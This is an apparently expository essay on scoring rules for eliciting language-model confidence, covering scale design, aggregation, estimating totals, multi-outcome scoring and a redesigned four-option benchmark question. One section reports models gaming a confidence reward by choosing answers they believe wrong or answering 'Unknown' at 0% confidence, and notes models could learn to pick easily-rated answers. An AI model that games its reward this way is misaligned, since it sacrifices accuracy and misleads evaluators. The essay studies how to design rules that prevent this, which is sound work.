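These calculations assume that the model can use any scale equally well. But in Dai and Wang's experiments on confidence ratings, the number of permitted values mattered in a way that geometry alone wouldn't predict. They compared scales from 0–5 to 0–100 and measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. On their measure, 0 means the ratings carry no information about correctness, and 1 means they carry all the information available to the model.

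All seven models did best on the 0–20 scale. GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 with 0–5, 0.95 with 0–20 and 0.92 with 0–100, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.78, 0.89 and 0.82. An ideal answerer should never do worse on a finer scale, because it could use every fifth number and ignore the rest. Dai and Wang suggest that models partly choose numbers out of habit. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42% of its ratings on the 0–100 scale.

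Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60 made the ratings worse in all six models tested. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The prompt defined the lowest number as "no confidence", so a model that kept writing 90 to mean 90% sure would have been using the new scale wrongly. The analysis may also have contributed, because one of its cut-offs for high confidence was nine tenths of the way up the scale. A rating of 95 therefore counted as high on the 0–100 scale but not on the 60–100 scale. The experiment shows that models adapt poorly to a redefined scale, but it is weak evidence against concentrating responses at the high end, because it didn't test ordinary probability ranges such as "80% to 90%", which keep their usual meaning.

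### Accuracy, decisions and crowds

Minimizing the average error makes sense for an evaluator who wants to estimate every credence, but not for one who has a single decision to make. Suppose a hospital will use a model's answer only if the model's credence in it is above 85%. One of the five cells from Lloyd's algorithm runs from 72% to 90% and contains about 40% of the model's credences, so the hospital couldn't tell whether to use those answers. With two responses divided at 85%, it could decide every case, although the typical error in estimating the credence would rise from 4 to 17 points.

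The best boundary is different again when an evaluator combines answers from many respondents. In *Eliciting Categorical Data for Optimal Aggregation*, Ho, Frongillo and Chen (2016) study an employer who wants to label items correctly. The employer and the workers know how common each label is, and each worker also sees noisy evidence about the item. The employer chooses an answer set whose cells form a power diagram, so that payments can make honest answers optimal, and then picks the most probable label given all the answers.

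Ho and colleagues prove that with two labels, two responses and one worker, the best boundary is at one half. With many workers, their numerical results put it at the prior probability, which is everyone's credence before seeing any evidence. Suppose 80% of images show carpet and 20% show granite, and each worker gets one clue that is right 70% of the time. A worker whose clue points to granite still has a credence of 63% in carpet, while one whose clue points to carpet has a credence of 90%. If the employer asks which is more likely, every worker says carpet, so their answers add no information, however many workers there are. If the employer asks whether the probability of carpet is above 80%, each answer reveals the worker's clue. With 25 workers, the best way of combining these answers labels about 99% of images correctly, compared with 80% when the employer asks which label is more likely.

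Ho and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 200 workers and 20 blurred pictures, of which 80% showed carpet and 20% showed granite. Some workers chose between the two labels and could earn four cents for each right answer on five scored pictures. The others said whether the probability of carpet was above 80%, and could earn two cents for a yes when the picture showed carpet and eight cents for a no when it showed granite. With these payments, a worker who gives carpet a probability of p expects to earn more from yes only when p is above 0.8, because only then does 2p exceed 8(1 − p). This group leaned towards granite more often, and its combined answers had considerably fewer errors.

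Majority vote worked best for combining answers to the ordinary question, while weighting each response by the evidence it implied worked best for the 80% question. Swapping the methods increased errors in both groups. In simulations with three labels, the point where the cells met also stayed close to the prior.

If workers report exact credences, the employer can do as well as if she had seen all the evidence herself. She can divide each worker's odds by the prior odds to isolate that worker's evidence, then multiply the results to combine it. This method requires the workers' evidence to be independent, which is a poor assumption for repeated samples from one language model. A hundred samples draw on the same training, so an evaluator who combined them this way would become far too confident.

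### Estimating a total

Sometimes the evaluator wants the sum of many credences. For example, the sum of a model's credences in its answers is the expected number of correct answers under those credences. Kahng and colleagues started from a similar problem in university admissions, where they wanted to estimate how many applicants would accept an offer by asking each one to choose a range for their probability of accepting.

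The errors may all point the same way and add up. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a credence of 0.81 in each answer, and the evaluator offers five equal ranges. Every response is "80% to 100%", so the evaluator uses the midpoint and estimates a total of 90, while the model's credences sum to 81. For n questions and k equal ranges, the squared error in the total can reach n²/(4k²), which is 100 here, so the total could be off by as much as 10.

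Kahng and colleagues avoid this by shifting the boundaries at random for each question. With five responses, they start with boundaries at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% and move them all down by the same random amount, between 0 and 25 points. The five responses count as 0, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A credence of 0.30 then counts as 25% with probability 0.8 and as 50% with probability 0.2, which averages 30%. Each estimate is cruder, but the errors average zero and tend to cancel in the total. For n questions with k responses each, the mean squared error of the total is at most n/[4(k − 1)²]. With five responses and 100 questions, the typical error in the total is therefore at most 1.25, whatever the credences are.

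If the evaluator knows how each credence is distributed and the credences are independent, random shifts are unnecessary. The evaluator can minimise the mean squared error of the total by finding the best boundaries for each question separately. Kahng and colleagues found in simulations that these tailored boundaries did clearly better than equal ones. Minimising the average absolute error instead is computationally intractable in general, because the problem can no longer be solved one question at a time.

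### Scoring against two outcomes

When payoffs depend on a single outcome, each response is best over one unbroken range of credences, so a two-response question can't get an answerer to say "sure" at credences below 10% or above 90% and "unsure" in between. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-Observation Elicitation* that scoring a response against two or more independent outcomes removes this limit.

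If an event has probability p each time, two independent outcomes match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The probability that two independent outcomes match is 0.82 at credences of 10% and 90%, and lower in between. Suppose "sure" gains 0.18 points if the outcomes match and loses 0.82 if they differ, while "unsure" always scores zero. An answerer who maximises expected points will then say "sure" when its credence is below 10% or above 90%. A similar score can elicit the variance. Half the squared difference between two outcomes equals the variance on average, so an answerer penalised by the squared distance between its report and that quantity does best by reporting honestly.

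The same geometry applies to two yes/no outcomes, but in a larger space. Together the outcomes have four possible results, and the probabilities of those results are the coordinates of a point. If the outcomes are independent and have the same probability of yes, the possible points form a curved arc. A flat boundary can separate both ends of the arc from its middle, so credences near 0 and near 1 can fall in the same cell.

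If the credences in three options are a, b and c, two independent outcomes match with probability a² + b² + c². Credences with the same match probability lie on a circle around the centre of the triangle of possible credences. An evaluator can therefore offer the answers "close to uniform", "intermediate" and "far from uniform", with boundaries at match probabilities such as 0.4 and 0.6. The credence (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) gives a match probability of 0.38 and is close to uniform, while (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives 0.96 and is far from uniform. The answer doesn't show which option has the highest credence. Using more than two outcomes allows more complicated curves, which some questions need.

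Most benchmark questions have no second outcome to score against. The capital of a country is the same every time someone looks it up, so two checks always match and "sure" always wins. Questions about a process do have repeated outcomes, such as how people in a population will answer a survey, whether patients from a certain group will recover, or what another model will write given a prompt. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues also mention repeated scientific experiments and engineering tests.

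The outcomes must also be independent given what the answerer knows. If it doesn't know the underlying rate, one outcome is evidence about the next. In the earlier coin example, both observers gave heads a probability of 0.5, but the one who had seen two tosses should give a probability of 0.60 that the next two match, and the one who had seen forty should give 0.51. A bet worth taking only if the probability of a match is above 0.55 would distinguish them. It would measure the amount of evidence behind the credence as well as the credence's distance from one half.

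### When a confidence question changes the answer

The simplest way to get more from a forced choice is to ask the model afterwards how confident it is, and to score that report too. But scoring confidence can reward choosing an answer believed to be wrong. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe someone who isn't sure which answer is right but is sure that a particular one is wrong. That person may do best by choosing that answer and accurately reporting that it is almost certainly wrong.

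Suppose a scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and subtracts twice the Brier penalty for the reported confidence. A model has credences of 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 and 0 in A, B, C and D. If it answers A and honestly reports 40%, its expected score is 0.40 − 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = −0.08. If it answers D and reports 0%, it scores zero, which is better. If the rule subtracted the penalty only once, A would have an expected score of 0.16 and would be the best answer.

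Tan and colleagues found that training can teach small language models this behaviour. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on questions about supplied texts, after removing two of each question's texts at random. On hard questions, its accuracy was 21.0% when only correctness earned a reward, 20.3% with a single Brier penalty and 9.6% with a double one. On easy questions, the figures were 62.7%, 63.2% and 53.0%. The double penalty thus reduced accuracy more on questions the model was less likely to get right, as the theory predicts. It hardly affected accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

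Tan and colleagues show that, under a proper scoring rule, giving the most likely answer remains a best policy if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when both are reported with the lowest confidence. Under the Brier rule, a wrong answer at 0% confidence scores zero and a right answer scores one minus the weight on the penalty, so the condition holds if the weight is no more than one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* had already proposed the version with a weight of exactly one.

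On a plain multiple-choice question, some payment scheme can always elicit the probability that the chosen answer is right without distorting the choice. Giving partial credit for near misses can make this impossible. Suppose the options are the numbers 1 to 4, and a guess that is off by one earns half a point. Here are two possible credences.

| Credences in 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Expected points for answering 2 | Expected points for answering 3 | Credence in 2 | Credence in 3 |
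|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Answers 2 and 3 tie in both rows and at every mixture of the two rows. To avoid favouring either answer, the combined score must keep them tied at all these mixtures. After answer 2, the honest report is always 40%, so the expected score changes linearly from one row to the other. After answer 3, the honest report rises from 20% to 40%. If each report is strictly best at its own credence, the best expected score follows a curve, as it does under the Brier rule. A curve and a straight line can't match everywhere, so no scoring scheme can both keep the answers tied and make each honest report strictly best.

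Pęski and Stewart prove that an evaluator can always ask instead about expected regret, which is how far the answerer expects to fall short of the best score available in hindsight. In the example, that best score is always one point, so the evaluator is in effect asking how many points the model expects to earn. The same approach applies to whole tests. Under the paper's conditions, no scheme can safely elicit the chance that a total score will exceed a cut-off, but a scheme can elicit the expected improvement from one half of a test to the other.

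Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?*, offer a remedy that works for any question of this kind. The evaluator asks how likely each possible answer is to be right, including those the model didn't choose, and scores all the reports. The confidence score then doesn't depend on which answer the model chose, so it gives the model no reason to change that answer. On an ordinary four-option question, this means combining a choice with probability marking. This makes the questionnaire longer, although Chen and colleagues show that fewer questions are enough when some reports can be calculated from others.

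Another remedy is to keep the confidence question secret until the respondent has answered. Pęski and Stewart doubt that this would work with people, who come to expect the question after a few rounds. A language model in a fresh session has no memory of earlier rounds, so an evaluator can record its answer and then, in a copy of the conversation, ask how confident it is. Secrecy doesn't help in training if the reward for the confidence report also reinforces the answer, because the model can then learn to choose answers for which its confidence is easy to rate.

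### A four-option question, redesigned

A benchmark question might ask which of Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and Uranus has the shortest day. If a model's credences are 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03 respectively, it correctly answers Jupiter and earns one point. The answer alone shows only that its credence in Jupiter is at least 0.25.

The evaluator first asks which range contains the probability that this answer is right. To reward an honest choice, the evaluator offers one bet at each boundary between ranges. A bet at probability p gains 1 − p if the answer is right and loses p if it is wrong, so the bet at 40% gains 0.6 or loses 0.4. Choosing a range means accepting every bet at or below its lower end.

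| Range | Payoff if the answer is right | Payoff if it is wrong | Expected payoff at a credence of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 40%, below 60% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| At least 60%, below 80% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| At least 80%, below 95% | 1.20 | −1.80 | −0.15 |
| At least 95% | 1.25 | −2.75 | −0.55 |

The model should choose the range from 40% to 60%. The wording assigns each boundary to one range because models often give round numbers such as 95. The payoffs also pass the check for distortion, since even in the lowest range a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. The model can choose the right range by taking the words literally, even if it ignores the payoffs, as the experiments on abstention suggest it might.

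In another copy of the conversation, the evaluator asks the same question with boundaries at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The model should now choose 50% to 70%. If its credence is the same in both copies, that credence must lie between 50% and 60%. Together, the two lists of five ranges distinguish nine intervals.

The evaluator then asks which option is most likely to be right if Jupiter is wrong, and gives half a point if the model names the correct answer. The model should say Saturn. Its credence in Saturn must be at least a third of the credence it doesn't give to Jupiter, so its credence in Saturn is between 0.13 and 0.50. Giving half a point instead of a full point matters if the model knows about this second question when it answers the first. With a full point, a model with no credence above 40% could name its two most likely options in either order without lowering its expected score.

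| Question | What the response shows | What the evaluator must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Which planet? | Credence in Jupiter is between 0.25 and 1 | The model picks the option it thinks most likely |
| Which range? | Credence in Jupiter is between 0.40 and 0.60 | The model follows the payoffs or reports the range honestly |
| Which range, with shifted boundaries? | Credence in Jupiter is between 0.50 and 0.60 | The credence is the same in both copies |
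| Which planet if not Jupiter? | Saturn comes second, with a credence between 0.13 and 0.50 | The model ranks the remaining options by likelihood, and the credence from the earlier copies still holds |

The order of Neptune and Uranus is still unknown, but the evaluator can ask for a range for each of the four planets if the order matters. An evaluator making one decision, such as whether to publish the answer without checking it, can use just two ranges, divided at the level of confidence the decision requires. To compare a model's average confidence with its accuracy across a benchmark, the evaluator can shift the boundaries at random from question to question, as Kahng and colleagues did.

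The two lists of ranges can also show when it is a mistake to assume that a single credence explains both answers. For example, no single credence would fit if the model chose 40% to 60% in one copy and 70% to 90% in the other. The evaluator could then give each list to several more copies. If the answers to one list vary as much as the answers to the two lists did, the model's credence or its choice of range is unsteady. If each list gets a steady answer but the two answers still conflict, the model is responding to the way the list is written.
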